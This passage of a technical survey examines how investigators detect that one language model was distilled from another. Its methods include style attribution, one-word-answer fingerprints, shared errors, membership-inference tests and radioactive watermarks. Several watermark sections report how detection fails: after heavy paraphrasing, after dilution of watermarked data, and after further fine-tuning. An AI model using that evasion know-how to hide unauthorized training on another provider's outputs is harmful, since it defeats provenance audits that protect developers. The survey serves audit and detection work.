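The models may have been guessing. A model can't recognise a style it has never seen, and even Fable 5.2 named the right developer for only 35 per cent of texts from the other eight companies. It named Moonshot for 93 per cent of the texts by Kimi-K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by Kimi-K2.6, which suggests that Moonshot's style changed with K3. But Fable 5.2 may not have had a chance to learn how K3 writes, because its knowledge ends in June 2026, between the releases of K2.6 and K3.

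Desai and colleagues checked this by looking at the reasons the three models gave. When the three attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude, they usually cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, as you would expect if they were guessing. For texts by Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, they cited several, including a dry wit. They had found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models, and a separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift. So the Kimi and GLM models probably did come to write more like Claude, though this doesn't establish how.

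### One-word answers to open questions

A question such as "Name a sound" has no right answer, so two models can't agree on it merely because both are capable. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models 96 such questions, typically eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each one-word answer. Forty answers were then enough to identify the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing.

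Most individual answers do little to distinguish one model from another, because models tend to give the same ones. The informative answers are the unusual ones that a model repeats. If most models name lavender when asked for a smell and one keeps naming petrichor, the scent of rain on dry ground, that model is easy to recognise. *Machine individuality* (2026) found a similar mixture of broad consensus and stable individual quirks when models rated words. A model that shares dozens of another model's quirks is unlikely to have them by chance.

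Parikh found such a pair in Palmyra X5, sold by the American company Writer, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B. Each is the other's closest match among the models compared. Writer has not said what model it built Palmyra on. On average, Palmyra's answers to a question were about ten times as probable under Qwen3's profile as under the next closest model's.

Parikh cautions that this similarity does not prove that one model derives from the other. Even if Palmyra does derive from Qwen3, Writer may not have distilled it. Writer could have started from Qwen3's weights, which anyone can download, and it has named GLM-5.2 as the base of Palmyra's successor. A close match in outputs doesn't show whether a model was trained on another model's text or started as a copy of it.

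An investigator also has to know which model is answering. Parikh tested 96 services that offered open-weight models, and 92 gave answers that matched the model they advertised. One of the other four served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. If Moonshot forwards some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then a comparison between Claude and Moonshot's model made through Moonshot's API could partly compare Claude with itself.

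### Shared wrong answers

A teacher who suspects two students of copying looks at their mistakes, because both could have got the right answers by studying. Raw agreement between models is misleading for the same reason. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90 per cent of a test right, and each question has four options. Both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they pick wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. They will agree on about 81.3 per cent of the test even though neither learned from the other.

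In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree, which is 0.813 in this example. A κ of 0 means the two models agree only that often, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option. When those probabilities are unavailable, an investigator can use just the chosen answers, as in this invented comparison.

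| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Expected agreement | 81.3% | 41.3% |
| Observed agreement | 87% | 65% |
| κ | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The strong pair agrees far more often, but the weak pair is more alike once you allow for accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler correction and looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choice would give 33 per cent. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

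These numbers could arise without widespread copying, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts three-quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest equally. Two unrelated models would then choose the same wrong option 59 per cent of the time when both were wrong (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), almost exactly the Helm average.

Accuracy matters even after this correction. On Helm, two models from the same company shared their errors 2.2 points more often than two from different companies, other things being equal. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation was associated with a 5.5-point increase in shared errors. Goel and colleagues likewise found, in a study of 130 models, that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they improve. Distillation between companies may be part of the reason,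 but neither paper tests for it. A follower that catches up with the leader by any means will probably share more of the leader's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also found a pair of models whose agreement is hard to attribute to chance. When Google's text-unicorn and an older Palmyra model from Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. Two Llama models, one based on the other, matched 97 per cent of the time. The first pair's even higher figure suggests a shared underlying model or an error in the data more than it suggests imitation.

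Rare mistakes that two models share may be the best evidence of copying in their answers, because there are few explanations other than copying when both give a wrong answer that almost no other model gives. But followers often discard the leader's wrong answers before training, which would remove some of this evidence. SCOUT correctly identified R1's students, whereas neither paper on shared errors tested whether its measure could identify a known student and its teacher.

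### Resemblance without queries to the leader

A suspect model can learn from the leader's text even if its developer never queried the leader. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on ChatGPT dialogues from UltraChat, a public dataset, made two unrelated companies' models hard to tell apart. Web pages can have a similar effect. DeepSeek, for example, has acknowledged that its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Two developers that buy data from the same supplier could also end up with similar models, even if neither has used the other's.

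A model can also pick up the leader's style through an intermediate model. Groups built 12 models on R1's students, and ten of them had no further training on R1's responses. SCOUT correctly named R1 as the source of those ten models' style, but it would be wrong to infer that the groups that released them had collected R1's answers. In the same way, a developer that trains on text from Kimi-K3 might produce a model that writes like Claude.

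### From a positive test to a probability

Suppose an investigator estimates, before testing, that 30 per cent of suspect models are distilled from Claude. The test flags 90 per cent of distilled models and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 suspect models, it would flag 270 of the 300 distilled ones and 140 of the other 700. A flagged model therefore has a 270 in 410 chance of being distilled, or about 66 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes with the false-positive rate and the investigator's starting estimate.

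| Distilled, before testing | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Probability that a flagged model is distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 30% | 2% | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |

A positive result is stronger evidence against a company that already appears in a provider's account records than against one picked at random. If the test had a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the result would be persuasive in the first case but only suggestive in the second.

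It is difficult to show that a test's false-positive rate is that low. SCOUT cleared both of its undistilled models, but a test that wrongly flagged half of all independent models would still clear two out of two a quarter of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, a researcher would have to test about 149 independently trained models without a false alarm, but Desai and colleagues' collection has 34 models from 11 companies. The control models should also have been exposed to as much of the leader's text on the web as the suspect has, and it is hard to find such models and be sure that they were not distilled from the leader.

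Running several tests helps less than it seems to, because the tests can be wrong for the same reason. If two tests each had a 20 per cent false-positive rate and their errors were unrelated, only 4 per cent of undistilled models would fail both, and the 66 per cent probability of distillation would rise to about 90 per cent. But an undistilled model that picked up Claude's style from the web might fail both a test of phrasing and a test of one-word answers. If the second test always agreed with the first, the probability would stay at 66 per cent.

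### Ancestry, direction and amount

Similarity is best at showing that two models have a common source, whether that is a body of text, another model's outputs or the same weights. It is less useful for identifying that source. *TokenPrint* (2026) could narrow down the source of each model distilled from R1 to a small group of related models, but had difficulty picking the exact one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with successive releases of one model.

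Similarity also does not show who copied whom. Sun and colleagues removed ChatGPT from their classifier's options and asked it to match each of ChatGPT's responses to the most similar remaining model. It chose Phi-4 for 56 per cent of them. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to learn from GPT, but this result alone could also suggest that OpenAI had copied Microsoft. Comparing successive versions of each model helps. Earlier Kimi models had fewer of Claude's traits than Kimi-K3, which suggests that Moonshot's model moved towards Claude's style, though it could have done so through a third model.

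The amount copied is the hardest thing to estimate. Lee and colleagues had a model rate the similarity of two models' answers from 1 to 5. When they trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to some of the test questions, the student's similarity rating to GPT-4o rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so more training increases resemblance. But the ratings can't be compared across models. On mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, and two of OpenAI's own models scored the same. R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on the same samples, scored 3.25.

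Similarity in writing style also doesn't match the account records. For May to July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi-K3 writes like Claude, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max reads more like GPT. Anthropic's figures may be wrong, or Alibaba may have used most of the answers to train earlier models, or to improve programming, which would leave little trace in short stories and opinion pieces.

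Most of these comparisons don't measure the coding, reasoning and agentic skills that the benchmark indices reward. The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 picked up its tone and layout but not its knowledge. A developer could also greatly improve its model's programming by training it on Claude's outputs, then train it to write in a different style. Even if a comparison reliably showed that Kimi-K3 had learned from Claude's text, it would not show how many of Kimi-K3's benchmark points came from that text.

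## Statistical tests for training on a particular teacher's outputs

Similar style is one sign that a suspect model learned from a particular teacher. A more direct sign is that the suspect model assigns unusually high probability to the teacher's text. Anyone can measure this token by token if the suspect model has open weights.

### Membership inference

Training on a text makes a model assign it a higher probability. Membership inference uses this effect to test whether a text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the investigator calculates the model's average loss per token on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

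This works well if the investigator has the exact training text. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. With both the question and the response, the simple loss score had an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the score rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the question alone, the AUC was 0.44, because fine-tuning had made the responses more probable but not the questions.

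Detecting distillation is harder because the investigator rarely has the answers that the follower collected, and the teacher will generate different ones if asked again. The investigator therefore has to test whether the suspect model predicts the teacher's outputs in general better than it would have without training on them.

A model's low loss on a teacher's outputs doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on them, because some teachers write plain text that any model predicts easily. The investigator also needs a reference, an estimate of how an independent model would score. The figures in this invented example are average losses per token.

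| Candidate teacher | Loss under the suspect model | Loss under the reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The suspect model and the reference model both predict A's text better than B's. But the suspect model's advantage over the reference is six times as large on B's text as on A's, which makes B the more likely teacher.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself

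Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the suspect model as the reference. They put about 200 public questions to each candidate teacher and score every answer by

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average losses per token under the reference and suspect models. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

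They tested the method on small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students whose mathematics scores had improved, and added a fourth candidate teacher, a Google model that had taught none of them. The method identified the right teacher for all 19, whereas using the suspect model's loss alone identified it for only two. The method also correctly identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released models with up to 70 billion parameters.

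Picking the most likely candidate assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues avoid this assumption by requiring the top candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on two separate sets of questions. They set the threshold using other models whose teachers they know. The table shows how well this worked in their own tests and in tests by Jang and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, SCOUT. The last column gives the number of cases in which the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates and the method identified another model as the teacher.

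| Tested by | Subject | Threshold set using | Teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Mathematics | Other students | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues | Mathematics | Other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | Mathematics | Other students | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | Mathematics | Other teachers | – | 10 of 19 |
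| Jang and colleagues | Conversation | Other students | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | Conversation | Other teachers | – | 12 of 19 |

The method is much less reliable when researchers can't set the threshold using known students of the teacher. Even the best result, no wrong accusations in 19 cases, is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 per cent. These cases all involve distilled models, so they don't show how often the method would flag a model that had no teacher.

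The smallest p-value in the tests with four candidate teachers is 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, the chance of picking the true teacher at random on 200 questions in a row. This rules out luck in the choice of questions, but it doesn't give the probability that an independently trained model would happen to favour the same teacher. Estimating that probability would require more independent models rather than more questions.

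Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. They compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B, from March 2025, with a preview version from November 2024, and R1 came out as the most likely teacher. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, so the dates fit. When they tested R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

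Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS-120B to use as a reference, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. Because the reference is so old, their scores may only reflect what recent reasoning models have in common, rather than OpenAI having distilled Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues call all these results preliminary.

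A second clue also depends heavily on the reference model. o1 often uses special characters, so a student of o1 should have a higher loss on o1's text when an investigator replaces those characters with codes. The replacement raised the loss of four known students by 0.06 to 0.07 and R1's by 0.94. But the increase for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 with one reference model and 0.32 with another.

### Training shadow models

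Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimate how independent models would score by training some themselves. These are called shadow models. The test has five steps:

1. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes out its reasoning for 500 questions.
2. The researchers fine-tune 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on the teacher's reasoning (distilled shadows) and 50 on reference answers (independent shadows). Each copy trains on a random half of the questions.
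3. They measure how well each shadow predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question, and fit one bell curve to the distilled shadows' scores and another to the independent shadows' scores.
4. They calculate how much more likely the suspect model's score on each question is under the first curve than under the second. They add up the logarithms of these ratios to get a total for the model.
5. They compare this total with the independent shadows' totals.

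The last step gives the p-value:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows with a total at least as high) / (M + 1)

Here M is the number of independent shadows. Chen and Du trained the suspect models separately from the shadows but used the same base model and procedure. At a significance level of 0.02, the test detected every distilled suspect and flagged none of the independent ones.

A single question provides only weak evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, but the evidence accumulates over many questions. If a distilled model outscores an independent one on 67 per cent of questions, it will do so on about 335 out of 500, compared with the 250 expected by chance.

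The independent shadow models were trained on reference answers, not on another model's reasoning. The study therefore shows that the test can distinguish a student of Qwen from a model with no teacher, but not whether it can distinguish a student of Qwen from a student of another teacher. A developer that had never queried Claude might still train on long reasoning traces from its own models, so independent shadow models trained on such traces, and on web pages containing Claude's text, would be a more realistic comparison.

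Chen and Du also trained suspect models on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. These models' totals fell, particularly when a different model wrote the paraphrases, but the test still flagged all of them at the 0.05 significance level.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle images and text. It uses reference models to avoid mistaking easy tasks or overlapping training data for distillation.

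### Screening fifty models

With 50 independent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. A suspect model gets this value if it outscores all 50 by any margin.

Suppose an auditor screens 50 models, none of which learned from the teacher, and flags every model with a p-value of 0.02 or less. Each model has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the auditor will get one on average (50 × 0.02). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

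The chance of a false alarm is slightly lower if the auditor compares every model with the same 50 shadows. A false alarm then occurs if the highest of the 100 totals belongs to a suspect model rather than a shadow. Because none of the suspects is distilled, the probability of this is 50 per cent. Either way, if the auditor also screened five distilled models and caught them all, about one in six accusations would be wrong.

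When many models are tested, the usual way to limit false alarms is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent across 50 models, a result should count as significant only if its p-value is 0.001 or lower, which requires at least 999 independent shadow models. Some watermark-based tests, such as the one in *Watermark Basins* (2026), compare the teacher's secret key with random decoy keys instead of training shadow models.

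Testing one model against several possible teachers creates more chances for a false positive. Rawat and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of rival candidates. An auditor who tests only one developer, because account records already point to it, doesn't need this correction.

### Finding the questions a model trained on

Zhang and colleagues take a model they know to be distilled and try to work out which questions were in its training data. This could reveal that a follower trained on benchmark questions, but it doesn't identify the teacher.

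Their method needs only the question. They noticed that a distilled model answers familiar questions with more certainty, especially at the start, so they have it write an answer and look at the first 300 tokens. The score is

score = (1/E) Σ (1 − p_i)^0.6

where p_i is the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote and E is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.06 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.58. A low score suggests that the model has seen the question.

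The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on each of three small datasets. Here the false-positive rate is the share of unseen questions that the method wrongly flags.

| Dataset | Source of the reasoning traces | AUC | Seen questions caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Gemini | 0.92 | 47% |
| LIMO | QwQ-32B and others | 0.73 | 34% |
| S1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 11% |

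Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the follower's model trained on 50 of them. At the S1 rates, the method would flag about 24 seen questions and four or five unseen ones. At the S1.1 rates, it would flag only five or six seen questions and still four or five unseen ones, so it would be almost useless for identifying which questions the model had seen.

An evaluator could check whether the follower's model scores higher on the flagged questions, but a higher score may only mean that those questions are easier. The method also depends on how many times the model was trained on the data. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.86 after five passes through the S1 data but only 0.58 after three. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the AUC for the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.92 to 0.69.

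### Applying the tests to a frontier model

| | Rawat and colleagues | Chen and Du | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Identify the teacher, if it is among the candidates | Test for one particular teacher | Identify questions in the training data |
| Needed from the suspect model | Token probabilities for given text | Token probabilities, or just its top choice for each next token | Token probabilities for its own answers |
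| Needed from the teacher | Outputs, preferably with reasoning traces | Reasoning traces for questions the follower asked | Nothing |
| Needed for comparison | An earlier version of the suspect model | Dozens of shadow models | Some questions known to be in or out of the training data |
| Largest student with a known teacher | 70 billion parameters | 3 billion | 32 billion |

None of the three methods needs the suspect model's weights, but open weights make token probabilities easy to obtain, so an investigator could get them from Kimi-K3. Getting suitable text from Claude and a suitable reference model would be harder.

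When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, their method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students. Anthropic could run the test with Claude's full reasoning traces, but these are hidden from ordinary customers, so outside investigators would have to rely on what the API shows.

An earlier Kimi model may be a poor reference for Kimi-K3, because Anthropic alleges that Moonshot was already distilling Claude by February 2026. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of using distilled references by applying Rawat and colleagues' method to the 12 models that various groups had built on R1's students. On mathematics questions, the method named R1 as the source for all 12 when the references were the original base models, but for only three when the references were R1's students. If Kimi-K2.6 learned from Claude, comparing Kimi-K3 with it could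 similarly hide much of what both models learned from Claude.

Chen and Du's test assumes that the teacher's owner has logs of the follower's queries and can use some of them as test questions. Anthropic may have such logs, but it would also need a base model like the one Moonshot started from, some idea of how Moonshot trained it, and enough computing power to fine-tune dozens of copies.

The mathematics results for the 12 models built on R1's students show that later training doesn't necessarily remove the evidence. On conversation questions, Rawat and colleagues' method identified R1 for none of the 12 models with one set of questions and for four with the other. Later training probably wasn't the main cause of these failures, because the method did almost as badly on R1's own students. However, Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning can make the original teacher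 impossible to identify. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not distil.

There is less evidence about models with several teachers. Jang and colleagues examined Dream-7B, which was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its grammar became more like that of both teachers, and the effect persisted in four later versions. This result came from SCOUT, which compares writing style rather than probabilities. Rawat and colleagues assume a single teacher in the final stage of training. They leave open which model their test would identify if one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

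Methods that identify a teacher seem more likely to work on frontier models than methods that identify individual questions. Rawat and colleagues' method worked on DeepSeek's own students of R1, which were trained on 800,000 samples, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method had an AUC of only 0.67 on a small model trained on 10,000 examples. But even R1's students had simpler training than a frontier model, which may learn from many teachers and then go through extensive reinforcement learning.

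### Detecting use without measuring its benefit

None of these methods estimates how much capability the teacher's outputs added. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on 32 of the teacher's answers. They also trained two copies of the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers to the same 1,000 questions, using Llama-3.3-70B's answers for the first copy and GPT-OSS-120B's for the second. The method identified the right teacher for both, although the first copy gained 2.8 points on MATH-500 and the second gained 13.6.

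A model can improve by training on a teacher's outputs without a test detecting the teacher. Rawat and colleagues' test missed six of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, although all seven had improved in mathematics. A test can also detect distillation when the student has improved little or not at all. Chen and Du trained their suspect models so that they performed about as well as the original base model, and their test still detected every distilled one.

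## What watermarks in a teacher's outputs can prove

A statistical test for distillation needs a good estimate of how an independent model would behave, which is hard to get for frontier models. A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a secret pattern, or watermark, in its model's text. An independent model is unlikely to favour that pattern, so if a follower's model does, its training data probably included some of the provider's text.

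### The green-list watermark

In 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that slightly changes which tokens a model picks. The provider keeps a secret key and repeats four steps for every token:

1. A formula combines the key with the preceding token or tokens to produce a random-looking number.
2. That number selects a "green list", which contains a fixed share, γ, of the model's vocabulary.
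3. The provider adds a small bonus, δ, to the raw score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted probabilities.

A bonus of 2, for example, multiplies a green token's odds against any token that isn't green by about 7.4 (e²). This affects the model's choice much more when several words are plausible than when one is nearly certain, as two example sentences from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) show. After "The weather today was cold and", suppose a model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast". If only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9 per cent. Even if every alternative is green and "Mathematica" is not, its probability falls only to 99.3 per cent.

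The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers don't see any word appearing suspiciously often. Anyone with the key can reconstruct each list and calculate a detection score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens scored and G is the number of those that were green. Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. If γ is 0.25, a 200-token passage written without the key should contain about 50 green tokens. A passage with 100 would have a z of 8.2, which would almost never happen by chance.

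Some newer watermarks don't change how often a model uses each word across many sentences. Claude uses a version of one, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "grey" and "overcast", and SynthID-Text derives that number from the key and the preceding words. After exactly the same few words, the key therefore always makes the same choices more likely, and a student model can learn these preferences.

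### Radioactivity

Sander and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on watermarked text retains a trace of the watermark. The idea came from computer vision. *Watermark Basins* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers marked images and could detect their use in training even when only 1 per cent of the training data was marked.

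*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) gives Sander and colleagues' formal definition of radioactivity. A watermarked dataset is radioactive at significance level α if a test can reject the hypothesis that a model was not trained on it, with a p-value below α.

The test is simplest if the suspect model has open weights. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the procedure. The investigator feeds the suspect model a watermarked text and records its top prediction for the token at each position. The investigator then runs the same watermark detector as before on these predictions, counting how many are green.

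The trace in a student can be much fainter than the original watermark, so the investigator needs more text to detect it. For example, γ might be 0.25 and 26.5 per cent of the suspect model's predictions might be green.

| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 265 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 | 3.5 | 0.0003 |

With 1,000 tokens, an independent model would show an excess of at least 1.5 percentage points about one time in seven. With 10,000 tokens, it would do so about three times in 10,000, because z for the same excess grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

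*TextSeal* (2026) tested whether three watermarks in a teacher's outputs could pass to a student trained on those outputs. It excluded every problem the student could already solve, so that each training example taught the student something new. All three watermarks passed to the student, with results far beyond the threshold for statistical significance.

### Counting repeated phrases once

The formula for z assumes that each token is independent evidence, but repeated phrases break this assumption. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so if a stock phrase happens to contain many green tokens, it contains them every time it appears.

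Suppose an independent model uses a stock phrase of four tokens 200 times in a 10,000-token sample, and two of the four happen to be green. The phrase contributes 400 green tokens instead of the expected 200. If exactly a quarter of the remaining tokens are green, as expected, z will be 4.6, a score an independent model should reach less than once in 500,000 tests. Yet a four-token phrase will have at least two green tokens about a quarter of the time. Counting the phrase only once removes nearly all of this false signal.

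Copying causes a similar problem in the open-weight test. The suspect model may repeat a green token just because it appeared earlier in the watermarked text. *TextSeal* therefore scores only the first occurrence of each sequence of preceding tokens within a text.

According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, the calculation also works only if the provider applied the watermark token by token. If the provider instead wrote several versions of a passage and kept the greenest, the text would consist of natural phrases that happened to be green. An independent model that writes similar prose would predict many of the same phrases and so falsely appear to have been trained on the watermarked text.

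### Detecting a student from its answers

If the suspect model is closed, its API may reveal only the text of its answers. Sander and colleagues also developed a test for this case, which scores the tokens in that text. It counts a token only if the tokens before it also appear in a sample of the teacher's watermarked text, and it counts each combination once. New combinations soon run out, and in *Watermark Basins* the test's detection rate peaked within the first half-million tokens and then fell.

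*Watermark Basins*, by researchers at Meta, proposes a method called WM-Basin that uses all of the text:

1. The provider asks the suspect model about 1,900 questions in one field, such as mathematics.
2. The provider's own model answers other questions in that field under the real key, then under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used.
3. A small separate model converts each set of answers into a direction, namely the change to its own weights that would make those answers more probable.
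4. The provider removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, because these reflect the subject and ordinary language.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect model's.

If the suspect model never learned from watermarked text, the real key is no different from a decoy and has a one in 1,000 chance of coming first. If it does come first, the p-value is 0.001.

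The teacher in the main experiment was a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The researchers used its watermarked solutions to mathematics problems to train 50 students from each of 24 models, which had 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They repeated this for three versions of the watermark, in which one, two or three preceding tokens determined the favoured tokens. The table gives the percentage of the 1,200 students that each test detected.

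| Preceding tokens used | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | Older test, 1% false positives | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | Older test, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 52 | 79 | 29 |
| 2 | 78 | 29 | 66 | 12 |
| 3 | 65 | 7 | 45 | 1 |

Anthropic says that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before", so the lower rows are probably the better guide to Claude.

Most of the students that WM-Basin missed had learned little. The two smallest models, for example, solved less than 2 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems even after distillation. This suggests that students that benefit from the teacher's text usually pick up its watermark too. But one 8-billion-parameter model solved 87 per cent of the problems, and WM-Basin detected only 24 per cent of the students built on it in the hardest setting (three preceding tokens and a 0.1 per cent false-positive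 rate).

The researchers also varied the watermark and the teacher, using a three-billion-parameter student. In the hardest setting, WM-Basin detected 78 per cent of students when the watermark was SynthID-Text. It detected only 30 per cent when the teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the largest of the four teachers they tried, and 88 to 100 per cent with the other three.

### False positives with a single key

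A researcher needs many independently trained models to measure a similarity test's false-positive rate. WM-Basin instead estimates its false-positive rate from decoy keys, which are far easier to produce than models. Generating the text for all 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on one graphics chip, and the provider can reuse that text for every suspect model.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over randomly chosen keys, and a provider may use one key for months. The researchers therefore tried each of the 1,000 keys on 43 models that had never been trained on the watermarked text, at three levels of randomness. At a threshold that should flag 5 per cent of such models, the median key flagged 4.3 per cent, but one key in ten flagged at least 9.9 per cent. The worst flagged between 23 and 26 per cent, depending on the version of the watermark. Chance alone would rarely push the worst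 key above 13.5 per cent, so a few keys do resemble ordinary text more than they should.

Before accusing anyone, a provider can reduce this risk by testing its key on models that were not trained on watermarked text. This will get harder as watermarked text spreads across the web, because providers will be able to rule out exposure for fewer new models.

### When the watermark does not show

A frontier developer fine-tunes its model on text from many sources, and this mixing could hide a watermark. In *Watermark Basins*, the WM-Basin detector did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of a student's 1,900 training examples were watermarked. It detected more than 90 per cent of students when 75 per cent of the examples were watermarked. A larger dataset might leave a detectable trace at a lower percentage, but the researchers did not test this.

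The investigator also has to test a student on the subject it was trained on. When the researchers gave programming questions to students trained on mathematics, WM-Basin detected between 1 and 5 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, depending on the version of the watermark.

Further training can weaken the signal, depending on the type of training. WM-Basin did no better than chance after supervised fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning in other subjects, even though the students had become slightly better at grade-school mathematics and only slightly worse at competition problems. After reinforcement learning, it still detected at least 93 per cent of students at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. This is encouraging because followers typically use reinforcement learning after they distil. But the reinforcement learning was far less extensive than a frontier developer's would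 be, and it changed the students' weights by less than a tenth as much as the fine-tuning did.

Pan and colleagues (2025) raise the question of robustness in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* The evidence in *Watermark Basins* suggests that watermarks can't prevent it if the follower rewrites the teacher's text before training on it. Light rewriting left the watermark detectable in most students, but more thorough rewriting removed nearly all of the signal from their answers without lowering their scores in grade-school mathematics. So if a developer had reason to expect a watermark, failing to detect one in its model doesn't show that it didn't distil from the teacher.

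A provider can recover some of this evidence by running the open-weight test on the exact answers that the follower collected. The provider must have kept those answers, and the suspect model must have open weights, as Kimi-K3 does. In *Watermark Basins*, running the test this way detected 82 to 97 per cent of the students that further fine-tuning had hidden from WM-Basin. *Watermark Basins* cautions that this shows the students still remember the original answers, not that they have a general preference for the watermark.

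### Marks designed to reach the student

An ordinary watermark leaves to chance how much of the pattern a student absorbs. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would make the mark most detectable after training, and have the teacher favour those tokens. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier methods for the same loss of quality in the teacher's answers. It worked even when they did not know what kind of model the student was.

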